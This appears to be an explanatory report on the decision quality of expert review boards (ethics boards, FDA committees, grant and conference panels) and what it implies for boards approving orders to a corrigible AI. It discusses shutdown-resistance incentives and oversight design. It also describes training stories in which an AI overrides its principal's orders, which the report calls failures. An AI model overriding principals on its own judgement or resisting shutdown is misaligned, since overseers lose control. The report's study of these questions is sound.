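# How well expert review boards decide, and what that predicts for boards approving instructions to powerful AI

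## What review boards do, and why one might approve orders to an AI

A review board is a standing group of experts that approves, refuses or advises on other people's proposals. A university must get approval from one before testing a treatment on patients, and a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States may have to present its case to another. Some writers on AI safety have suggested that a similar board should have to approve important orders before they reach a powerful AI system. Existing boards have decided many cases, and their record is the nearest thing to evidence about how such a board would behave.

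### An AI that does what it is told

The case for a board starts from AI that researchers call corrigible, meaning that it follows the instructions of whoever is in charge of it and lets them correct it or shut it down. The person or body in charge is called the principal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the usual definition of corrigibility, which dates from 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs its safety measures or at least reports that they have broken, and it makes sure that any new system it builds is corrigible too.

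Designers have usually tried to add these habits to an AI that already has some other goal. But a system with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes dropping the other goal. The system would have one overriding aim, to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. If told to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and offer to flag side effects. It would then carry out the order while keeping it easy to change or halt. Whether anyone can train such a system is an open question, and Harms has since abandoned his original mathematical definition of the aim.

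Potham and Harms include short stories meant to teach a model corrigible behaviour, some of which show an AI failing. In one, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. In another, the principal orders all the food in a pantry thrown away, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Both count as failures because the AI is serving something other than the principal's control. The standard is deliberate, since an AI that overrides bad orders on its own judgement can override good ones too, and nobody knows how to give an AI judgement that people could safely trust. But if a model learns to be corrigible in this sense, it will carry out the principal's mistakes as skilfully as the principal's good ideas.

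An AI that obeys its principal will also carry out the principal's selfish ideas. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on constructing goals that accept later changes, warns that this openness to change lets someone turn an AI away from the public good and towards a few private interests. The paper calls for care over who may make changes and what they may change, and mentions oversight bodies as one possible safeguard.

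Carey and Everitt put the dependence on the human into mathematics, for the simplest case of a single request to shut down. Write H = 0 when the human asks for shutdown, S = 0 when the system really does shut down, and U for how well things turn out for the human, with zero as neutral. Obedience is then

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

which means that if the human asks, the system certainly stops. Obedience alone guarantees very little, because the human may fail to ask. So they add a condition called vigilance:

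if E[U | what the human knows] < E[U with shutdown | what the human knows], then H = 0.

Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on looks worse than stopping. A third condition, caution, requires that shutting down is not expected to leave the human worse off than neutral. If all three conditions hold, the expected outcome is provably at least neutral. The proof fails without vigilance, which depends on the people as well as on the machine.

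An approving board is an attempt to supply vigilance through an institution. The proof covers a single yes-or-no request, not open-ended orders, so it applies to boards only by analogy. Under its definition, a human who always demands shutdown is perfectly vigilant, however little she knows, but the more she knows about what the system will do, the fewer needless demands she has to make to stay vigilant. Similarly, a board that refused everything would never make a false approval (letting through a proposal it should have stopped), but it would be useless. Whether a board can be safe without many false refusals (stopping good proposals) depends largely on the quality of its information.

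### Where the board would stand

Potham and Harms mention the idea in a single line. They list "institutional review boards for high-stakes deployments" as one of the governance measures their plan would need, along with certification of principals, legal liability, and technical limits that hold no matter who gives the order. They do not describe how the boards would work.

In the basic arrangement, the principal writes an instruction, and a person or a rule decides whether it is important enough to need review. If it is, staff prepare a file and the board votes. The board gives no orders of its own, and the AI acts on an important instruction only if the board approves it.

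*Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the people directing a very powerful AI would be tempted to use it for themselves, and that their overseers would face the same temptation. It proposes that the AI carry out a task only if both the programmers and the overseers agree. This requirement has to hold in practice as well as on paper. It would give no protection if the overseers could rebuild the technology within a month so that it answered only to them.

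*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest design. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought human-level AI development into a single project, overseen by a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from an act of Congress. The board would vote before the project trained a large model at a new scale of computing power, and again before staff used a new model for particular kinds of research. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a given setting. A simple majority could approve decisions that the project could reverse, but more serious ones would need a supermajority. She wants the board to stick to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that the two can't be sharply separated. Separating them would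 be even harder for a board that ruled on instructions instead of models and permissions, since whether an order is wise is seldom a purely technical matter.

Such a board could see only a small part of what an AI does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says humans cannot approve every step an AI agent takes. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues that society has controlled physicians, judges and financial officers by imposing requirements at the moment of action, not by watching them deliberate. It proposes that separate, authoritative sources attest to the relevant facts before an AI agent acts, for instance that someone has checked a drug interaction or that a licence is valid. This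 seems right for facts that are on record, but somebody still has to judge whether an order is a good idea.

### Ethics boards

Much of the evidence on how well expert boards decide comes from ethics boards, which must approve research on people. Britain calls them research ethics committees, and America calls them institutional review boards, or IRBs. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-348* (1974), the National Research Act, gave IRBs their legal basis. It followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men to observe the course of syphilis. The act required any institution seeking a federal health grant for research on people to show that it had set up a board to protect the subjects' rights. It also created a national commission of eleven members, exactly five of them researchers. The commission was told to consider, among other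 things, how to evaluate the boards' performance, for which there is still no accepted measure.

According to IFP, a think tank that wants to reform the system, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the requirement in 1981 to all clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them, and in 1991 fifteen federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations known as the Common Rule. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report from Congress's audit office, puts the number of these boards in the United States at about 2,300. Most are at universities. Independent boards, which work for a fee, reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

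*Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the current regulations from the federal health department (HHS), requires each board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review except to answer questions. The board may invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote. The FDA's regulations, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also require at least five members.

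To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept risks as low as they can and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge gained. It must also consider consent, privacy and whether participants are chosen fairly. HHS tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as risks. A board for AI instructions could hardly work under that rule, since long-range effects are a large part of the reason for having such a board.

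Only some studies go before the full board. Some low-risk work, such as anonymous surveys or studies of ordinary classroom teaching, is exempt and normally gets only an administrative check. Expedited review covers minor changes to approved studies, as well as work whose procedures are on a published list and carry no more than minimal risk. The chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve this work or require changes on the board's behalf, but only the full board can refuse it. Everything else, including every trial of a treatment, needs full board review. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

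In the early years, unpaid professors did most of this work. According to IFP, this changed after several research scandals, when HHS suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance specialists, who now do much of the work on a proposal before any board member reads it.

### FDA advisory committees

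The other main source of evidence is the FDA's advisory committees. The agency decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and it may ask a panel of outside experts for an opinion when a case is difficult or contentious. The members are mostly physicians and other scientists, including statisticians, often with a patient or consumer representative.

A meeting usually takes one day, and most of it is public. Members receive briefing papers beforehand from both the company and the agency's reviewers. The company presents its evidence, the reviewers present their analysis, and the members question both. Patients, doctors and anyone else who has signed up can then speak at an open hearing. In the afternoon the committee takes up the agency's list of questions. Some are only for discussion, but others require a vote, typically on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use.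 Members vote yes, no or abstain, then take turns explaining their votes for the record.

The vote is not binding, and the FDA can go against it when it makes its decision later. The question, the vote and the agency's decision are all on record, so researchers can compare them.

### Other bodies, and the power to block

Four other kinds of body fill gaps in the evidence. Grant panels are made up of scientists who score research proposals so that a funder can choose among them. Animal research committees approve or refuse experiments on animals, much as ethics boards do for experiments on people. Interest-rate committees, such as the Bank of England's, vote on the same kind of question at regular meetings and publish the result. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of judges, not technical experts, but it rules in secret on government surveillance requests and usually hears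 only the government's side. A board reviewing classified orders to an AI may be in a similar position.

These bodies differ in how much power they have over the final decision. An ethics board can stop a study. Under the HHS regulations, the institution's officials may not approve research without the board's approval, though they may reject research it has approved. Animal research committees and the surveillance court can also block the requests they review. An interest-rate committee makes the decision itself. FDA committees and most grant panels only advise.

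Hastings-Woodhouse finds the same split in the history of nuclear oversight. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that was considering the use of the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. The present Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has more standing, because the Department of Energy must let it into its facilities and answer its recommendations, though the department may still reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding policy on reactor safety. AI companies' own review bodies also divide in this way. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content, with a Microsoft committee that advises the leadership.

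A board for AI instructions would need the power to block them. A corrigible AI acts on the order it receives, and a principal who is free to ignore advice is most likely to do so when most confident, so advice alone would not protect against a confident mistake. In legal terms, the ethics board is therefore the closer model. The FDA committees show in more detail how experts vote, but their members know that someone else decides, and people may vote differently when their own vote is final.

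### Four complaints to test

Critics often make four complaints about review boards, and each would be serious for a board that approves a principal's orders to a powerful AI. The first is that boards are inconsistent. One board may approve a proposal that another rejects, which would mean the outcome depends on who the members are. The second is that boards are too cautious. People blame a board for the harm it let through but seldom for the benefit it held up, so its members have a reason to refuse proposals or attach too many conditions. (Some critics of drug approval say the opposite, that the committees are too lenient, and we need evidence to tell which view is right.) The third is delay, which does some harm even when the board approves, and would do more if the AI worked far faster than the board. The fourth is that boards defer to their staff. Staff often decide which cases the members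 see, write the summaries they read, and frame the questions they answer, so a board with full legal power to refuse may in practice be ratifying a decision its staff have already made.

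## How to tell whether a board decides well

The complaint that boards are inconsistent is the easiest of the four to test, because a researcher can give two boards the same proposal and compare their answers. But boards can be consistent without being right. Two boards that approve everything will always agree, and so will two boards that share the same mistaken idea of what is dangerous. Disagreement is more informative, because if one board approves a proposal and another refuses it on the same facts and under the same rules, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, though we may not know which.

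### Scatter and bias

Suppose four boards each estimate the chance that a study will seriously injure someone, and the true figure is 10 percent. If they answer 2, 6, 14 and 18 percent, they are right on average, but their estimates are scattered. If they answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 percent, they nearly agree, but they share a bias, since all of them are too low. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average. On that measure, scatter and bias add up:

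average squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The scattered boards score 0 + 40 = 40 and the biased boards score 36 + 0.5 = 36.5, so they do about equally badly. But someone who compared the boards' estimates only with one another would fault the scattered boards and praise the biased ones.

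Averaging several independent estimates reduces scatter but not bias. The complaint that boards are too cautious is about bias, so nobody can settle it by showing how much boards agree. Settling it requires some outside knowledge of the right answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Even consistency takes some care to measure, because boards that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

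κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two boards agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. Kappa is 1 if the boards always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose each board approves 90 percent of its cases. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both would refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Now suppose they actually agree on 88 percent. That sounds good, but

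κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

so the boards achieve only a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Out of 100 proposals, both boards approve 84, both refuse 4, and they split on the other 12. Each board refuses 10, and the other board would have approved 6 of those 10. A researcher with a refusal in hand would care much more about that figure than about the 88 percent.

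Kappa also depends on how often boards approve. If both boards approved half their cases, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 88 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Comparing kappas from boards with very different approval rates is therefore risky, and a good study also reports the raw agreement. If both boards approve everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

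### Right and wrong decisions

Measuring accuracy requires a different kind of count. Suppose a board receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of which would do serious harm. It stops 80 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the other 990.

| | Harmful proposals | Sound proposals | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board refuses | 8 | about 50 (false refusals) | about 58 |
| Board approves | 2 (false approvals) | about 940 | about 942 |
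| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This board is right about 95 percent of the time. A board that approved everything without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time, so the overall share of correct decisions is a useless measure when harm is rare. About six in seven of this board's refusals are mistakes, but that doesn't show that it decides badly. It wrongly refuses only one sound proposal in twenty, and those mistakes outnumber its correct refusals because there are so many more sound proposals than harmful ones.

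To judge the board, we need both error rates and some estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. The board stops 8 harmful proposals but also refuses about 50 sound ones. Leaving aside delay and expense, it is worth having if a harmful proposal does more than about six times as much damage as a sound one does good. Suppose the board becomes stricter and stops 9 of the 10 harmful proposals but refuses 15 percent of the sound ones. It then stops one more harmful proposal by refusing 99 more sound ones, which makes sense only if the harm is about a hundred times as large as the benefit, so a board can be worth having and still be too strict.

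The table leaves out a common decision, approving a proposal subject to changes. A change that removes a real danger protects people as well as a correct refusal would, and the study can still go ahead. A pointless change is a smaller error of the same kind as a false refusal.

### Why the table is usually blank

We normally know only how many proposals a real board approved and how many it refused, not how many in each group were harmful and how many were sound.

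A board's refusals are harder to judge than its approvals. Nobody tries the proposals it refuses, so nobody can observe the harm a refusal prevented or the benefit it blocked. *The Problem*, a statement by AEREO, a research consortium that studies ethics boards, says that researchers have studied the burdens of review well but its benefits very little, partly because it is harder to show that a board prevented harm than to document harm that happened.

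The outcomes of approved proposals can be observed, but serious harms are rare and may take years to appear. In the invented example, a board that misses 20 percent of harmful proposals lets 2 through on average, and a board that misses 40 percent lets 4 through. With only 10 harmful proposals, though, chance can easily hide the difference. The better board would let through 4 or more about one time in eight, and the worse board would let through 2 or fewer about one time in six. It could take several thousand proposals to tell the boards apart with any confidence.

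Judging a board by how often research harms participants requires a record of those harms. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, points out that no system keeps one, and that even with such a system it would be hard to say which harms were the board's fault. The researchers may have departed from the plan the board approved, or the risk may have been unforeseeable.

Experts may also disagree about what a board should have required even after the results are in. GAO describes the SUPPORT trial, in which researchers at 22 American sites randomly assigned premature infants to a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. Infants on less oxygen had lower rates of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees ethics boards, found that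 the consent forms approved by the lead university's board had left out foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. It was still finalising that guidance in January 2023, long after the trial's results were known.

### Ways of finding out

Researchers have several ways around these obstacles, and each reveals something different. The simplest is to send the same file to many boards, as England's research ethics service has done in a series of exercises. This directly measures how much the boards' decisions vary and, with enough files, gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance), but it doesn't show which boards were right.

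Ordinary practice sometimes produces the same evidence by accident. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical research, each site in a trial without federal funding may have its own board review the same document. HHS regards this as wasteful, and the FDA is considering a rule that would require a single board for such trials. The rule might well save time, but it would also remove a source of data on how consistently boards decide.

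Researchers can measure a board's accuracy by writing a proposal with known flaws, such as a dangerous dose or a consent form that omits a risk, and counting how many the board catches. This gives a detection rate, like the 80 percent in the invented example. Adding some sound proposals also gives a rate of false refusals. The test can only contain flaws that its designers thought of and agreed were flaws, so the results are weak evidence of how well the board catches new or disputed dangers. Members who know it is a test may also read more carefully than usual.

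A covert submission avoids that last problem. In 2009 GAO investigators invented a medical device and sought approval to test it from three independent, fee-charging ethics boards. One board approved it, then agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and later closed. The investigators also registered a nonexistent ethics board with OHRP. Officials said they lacked the staff to check registrations and did not think checking them was worthwhile.

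The 2009 test proves that a serious failure was possible, but not how common such failures were. Even if the three boards had been a random sample, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 90 percent. A larger covert test would be much more useful, but it would mean deceiving many volunteers and taking up time they need for real studies.

Researchers can also study a rule change by comparing votes before and after it. In 2007, for instance, the FDA had its committee members start voting all at once instead of one after another. Ideally, researchers also follow a similar body whose rules stayed the same, since other things may have changed in the meantime. This method can show that a rule affected how people voted, but researchers also need to know how the cases turned out to show that it made the votes better.

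The most direct way to test a board's approvals is to track their outcomes, which works best where someone keeps good records for years, as with drugs on the market. Refusals are harder to test because refused proposals usually don't go ahead. Sometimes another board approves the same proposal, or an agency overrules its advisers and proceeds, and the outcome shows what the refusal would have prevented. But these cases are unlikely to be typical, because somebody thought the proposal good enough to pursue anyway.

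Random assignment gives a clearer estimate of how many refused proposals are sound. Suppose an office randomly assigns 1,000 proposals to a lenient board and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient board approves 950, of which 5 turn out to be harmful, and the strict board approves 850, of which 2 do. Since the two groups of proposals were alike on average, the lenient board's 100 extra approvals account for roughly 3 extra harms, so about 97 of every 100 proposals that only the strict board would refuse are sound. Economists use this method to study judges. It assumes that the lenient board would approve everything the strict one would, and it can't show how many of the proposals that both would refuse are sound. To learn that, someone would have to approve a few of them at random, which is hard to defend if the possible harm is serious.

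Finally, a statistical model can estimate accuracy from the votes alone. Suppose three members vote on every proposal. There are eight possible patterns of yes and no, and their shares must add up to 100 percent, so the voting record supplies seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of proposals that are harmful and two error rates for each member. A long enough record can therefore determine all of them without anyone knowing the right answer to any case. However, the model has to assume that members do better than guessing and make their mistakes independently, which the votes of three members cannot test. If members share a blind spot or follow whoever speaks first, the model will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

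### What regulators check instead

The agencies that oversee American ethics boards rely mainly on inspections, which check whether a board follows the regulations. GAO found that these agencies inspect few boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13 percent of the organisations that run boards under its authority. OHRP carried out about seven a year, covering less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees.

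When OHRP does inspect, it inspects more thoroughly than the FDA. Its teams of eight to ten people examine 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two board meetings, whereas the FDA's inspectors look at no more than three studies. In 52 percent of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the board had broken a rule. The FDA reached its most serious finding in 4 percent of all its inspections. These figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that either agency's standard is wrong, but checking at most three studies seems likely to miss many problems.

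In its warning letters, the FDA most often cited boards for inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board could correct both and still make the same decisions. Some of OHRP's findings were more directly about the decisions, for example that a board had approved research without enough information about the risks.

The agencies also choose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each one reviews, and GAO found that these numbers were unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board. OHRP does not verify the figures. Without a reliable count of cases, no one could calculate even a crude error rate for each board.

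GAO's main finding was that neither agency had ever assessed how well ethics boards protect people, because neither had worked out how to do it. GAO also questioned 11 organisations that run boards, a sample too small to represent the rest. Nine collected some performance data, mostly on the number of reviews, how long they took, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Three tracked unexpected problems, complaints or misconduct in the studies they had approved, and only one surveyed the participants. Many organisations also pay for accreditation by an outside body, but officials at both agencies said there was no evidence that it improves a board's quality.

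This emphasis on speed and paperwork is understandable. Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that administration and decisions need different kinds of measures. The number of days from submission to decision is easy to record and compare, but people can't measure the quality of a decision until they agree on what a good one is.

### Attempts to measure effectiveness

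GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to find ways of measuring boards' effectiveness, and suggested mock proposals, audits of meetings by other boards, and surveys of members, researchers and participants. HHS passed the problem to its advisory committee on research with people, which replied in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023). The committee suggested defining an effective board as one whose well-trained members have the right expertise and deliberate carefully, in ways that protect participants without burdening researchers too much. Most of that definition describes how a good board works, but members could deliberate carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

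In the short term, SACHRP recommended more use of existing standards, such as inspections, accreditation and staff training, but conceded that these were "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It called training a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for an easily measured substitute for the result people care about. Well-trained members may still be overworked, for example. SACHRP also asked for grants to study how to measure effectiveness properly.

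Its definition came from a paper led by Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), the group behind *The Problem*. AEREO has been working on the question since May 2018, and its members include people who run boards, ethicists and researchers. Much of its work so far has described what boards do. For *A Snapshot of U.S. IRB Review of COVID-19 Research in the Early Pandemic*, Taylor, Serpico, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues (2021) invited 32 members to report every COVID-19 study their boards had received by the end of May 2020, with the type of review and the number of days it took. This is useful evidence about speed, but it can't show whether the boards approved the right studies. In its *Recommendations*, AEREO urges boards to pay less attention to metrics for their own sake and more to what happens to participants, including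 whether they understood what they had agreed to and whether their injuries were avoidable.

OHRP and the FDA held a public webinar on the effectiveness of review boards in October 2024. *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources* (Salim, 2025) reports that the speakers considered four ways to assess it: checking whether researchers follow the approved plan, accreditation and peer review, the experience of research participants, and the quality of the board's discussion. One speaker warned that participants may have a bad experience for reasons outside the board's control. The panel concluded that the field still needed to agree on what "effectiveness" means.

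Since then the federal effort has lost most of the people who were working on it. HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025, according to its *SACHRP Committee* page. Public Citizen, a campaign group, says OHRP had about 10 staff left that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength. Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that OHRP's director lost her job that July after six months, and that she had by then arranged for another department to pay for someone to study the 2018 regulations.

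GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open, and its latest progress notes date from June 2024. The FDA had made the most definite promise, to inspect every independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would have taken about three times as many inspections as the FDA had the resources for.

By 2026 HHS had shifted its focus to speed, and its proposals for ethics boards in the TrialBlazer plan aim to reduce delays and duplicate reviews. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that also supports AEREO, recommends in its policy paper *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* that Congress order HHS to develop metrics for boards to use in assessing the quality of trials, and to make patient protection part of its standard of effectiveness.

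AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) lists as future work a count of "catches", meaning problems that a board found in a proposal and that could have hurt participants. This study would do the most to fill in the error table, but even a good count would cover only the dangers that boards notice. Estimating how many they miss would also require planted flaws or data on later outcomes. AEREO is further along with a bank of past decisions that boards could consult as precedents. Using it would probably make boards' decisions more alike, but would make them more accurate only if the precedents were right.

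## Whether different boards reach the same decision

When several ethics boards review the same easy proposal, they may well reach the same verdict for different reasons, but on harder proposals they often disagree about the verdict too. Researchers have been sending the same proposal to several boards since at least 1982, and the usual summary of their findings is that boards agree on the verdict but not on the reasons. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, credit this view to several earlier works, including a comparison by Edwards and colleagues (2007) and a systematic review by Abbott and Grady (2011).

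### One proposal, many boards

In the 1982 experiment, Goldman and Katz sent three proposals to 32 boards at major American universities, and 22 boards took part. Each proposal raised serious ethical problems, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a digest of research on American boards, a substantial number approved the flawed designs. But the digest gives no count, and the abstract of Goldman and Katz's paper conflicts with it, so the experiment is poor evidence about the boards' verdicts. It is better evidence about their reasons. The boards were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms, but they did not pick out the same deficiencies.

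The chair of one of the 22 boards later objected that judging scientific design was not a board's job, though Goldman and Katz thought it was. If boards disagreed about this, some may have passed over the design flaws because they saw no reason to look for them, and more careful reading would not have helped.

England's Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinated 67 boards when Trace and Kolstoe wrote, regularly runs an exercise of this kind. With the researchers' permission, it sends a real application that has already been reviewed to about 20 boards. Each board discusses the application at a meeting and sends in its minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two of these exercises.

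In one exercise, 15 boards considered a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning the researchers must make changes or answer questions before the board decides, and six gave an unfavourable one. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some boards refused and others did not. In the other, 20 boards considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborn babies to sleep beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The boards that refused cited safety or the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers, whom some other boards considered necessary to the research.

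To measure agreement on reasons, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the boards' comments into themes, 130 for the herbal trial and 87 for the sleep boxes. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the boards raised it. Each board then gets a consistency score:

score = top themes the board raised / all themes the board raised

A board that raised 35 themes, 5 of them top themes, scores 5/35 = 0.14. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes. So for the herbal trial, about three-quarters of the points a typical board raised either did not occur to most of the other boards or did not seem to them worth recording.

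The score makes boards look less consistent than they were. The herbal exercise had only eight top themes, so a board that raised 35 themes could not have scored above 0.23 even if it had raised all eight. In the sleep box exercise, one board raised 13 of the 14 top themes but scored only 0.30 because it raised 30 other themes, while a board that raised just 7 of the 14 scored 0.44. Boards raised an average of 5 of the 8 top themes for the herbal trial and about 9 of the 14 for the sleep boxes. These averages make boards look more consistent than they were, because top themes are by definition the ones that many boards raise.

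The score also leaves out each board's decision and treats all themes as equally important. Twelve of the 20 boards commented on typing errors, grammar or layout in the sleep box study's information sheet, so those comments count as a top theme. A board would lose points for being the only one to notice a real danger.

Unlike in ordinary review, the boards in these exercises know that the HRA is comparing them, and they cannot question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe suspected that, as a result, some boards commented excessively while others made little effort. For the herbal trial, the number of themes ranged from 9 to 37.

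Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided both problems by covertly submitting a real trial with the HRA's help. The HRA asked 88 boards whether they would accept a disguised application at some point, and 27 agreed. The researchers sent theirs to 12 of these boards, whose members did not know which application it was.

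The trial, called WHEAT, would randomly assign premature babies who need blood transfusions to have their milk feeds either stopped or continued during the transfusion. Hospitals differ in which they do, and nobody knows which is better at preventing a serious gut disease. Staff would explain the trial to parents and enrol the baby unless the parents opted out. The researchers accepted most of the changes boards asked for, but defended opt-out consent and three other features of the design. They standardised their written replies so that every board had the same information.

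Nine boards eventually approved the trial, and three refused it because of its opt-out consent. Four of the nine had raised no concern about opt-out consent. The other five had asked for justification or for safeguards such as a written record of the parents' decision, and one of these five had at first called the opt-out approach unethical. One of the boards that refused thought opt-out consent could be justified in some studies but not in this one, and another said it did not recognise the concept.

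On other points the boards largely agreed. None objected to collecting the trial's data from electronic patient records. Ten objected to the same passage in the parents' information sheet, which suggested that a baby might be safer inside the trial than outside it, and nine of the ten then accepted a reworded version. But one board wanted the sheet rewritten to make sure it covered everything in the official guidance, while another found its two pages rather long.

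### Verdicts and reasons

Contrary to the usual summary, the WHEAT boards split on the verdict, but those that refused agreed on the reason. The two HRA exercises also produced split verdicts. One way to compare the three is to calculate how often two boards picked at random would have given the same verdict. For the herbal trial, 15 boards make 105 possible pairs. Both boards gave a provisional opinion in 36 pairs and an unfavourable one in 15, so 51 pairs agreed, or 49 percent.

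| Proposal | Boards | Verdicts | Pairs of boards that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| WHEAT | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 59% |

Two boards that tossed coins would agree half the time. But all three proposals were harder than average, so these results don't show that boards decide at random. Trace and Kolstoe thought the herbal trial particularly contentious, and the WHEAT researchers had built in features they expected to cause argument. Some of the refusals in the HRA exercises would probably have softened if the boards could have talked to the researchers.

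The usual summary holds up better in everyday work, but that is partly because boards that approve most applications subject to changes will disagree mainly about the changes. The National Academies also describe a survey of boards at 61 American institutions, covering research reviewed in 1974 and 1975. Boards asked for changes or more information in half of all projects, but 14 percent of boards modified every study they saw, while 22 percent modified no more than a third. The boards were reviewing different studies, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if one board requires a new consent procedure and another only wants a spelling mistake corrected, they have made different decisions even though the official verdict is the same.

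### Animal experiments, conference papers and grants

Bodies that have reviewed many proposals twice provide better figures on verdicts. Among these, the closest parallel to ethics boards is animal research committees. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) recruited a random sample of 50 such committees in the United States. Each committee supplied three proposals for behavioural experiments it had recently reviewed, and another committee reviewed them again. Over the 150 proposals, the two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee disapproved a proposal, the other approved it.

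This is the worst result in the literature, and the study's design may have made it somewhat worse than it would be in real life. The original committees were dealing with colleagues at their own institution, while the second committees were reading strangers' paperwork for a study. The paperwork was also bad, and two committees that have to guess what a researcher intends will often guess differently. Reviewers found 61 percent of the proposals hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

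The largest experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43, or 26 percent. That gives a kappa of 0.33. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees split on 203, or 23 percent, for a kappa of 0.34. By then the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers, so growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions less consistent.

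In both years, each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Rejections were more consistent. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other.

After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers the other committee's discussion of papers on which the two had disagreed, and asked them to explain the split. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the reviewer conceded that the other committee was right. But some splits occurred because one committee had missed a faulty proof or a flaw in the method that the other had found. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

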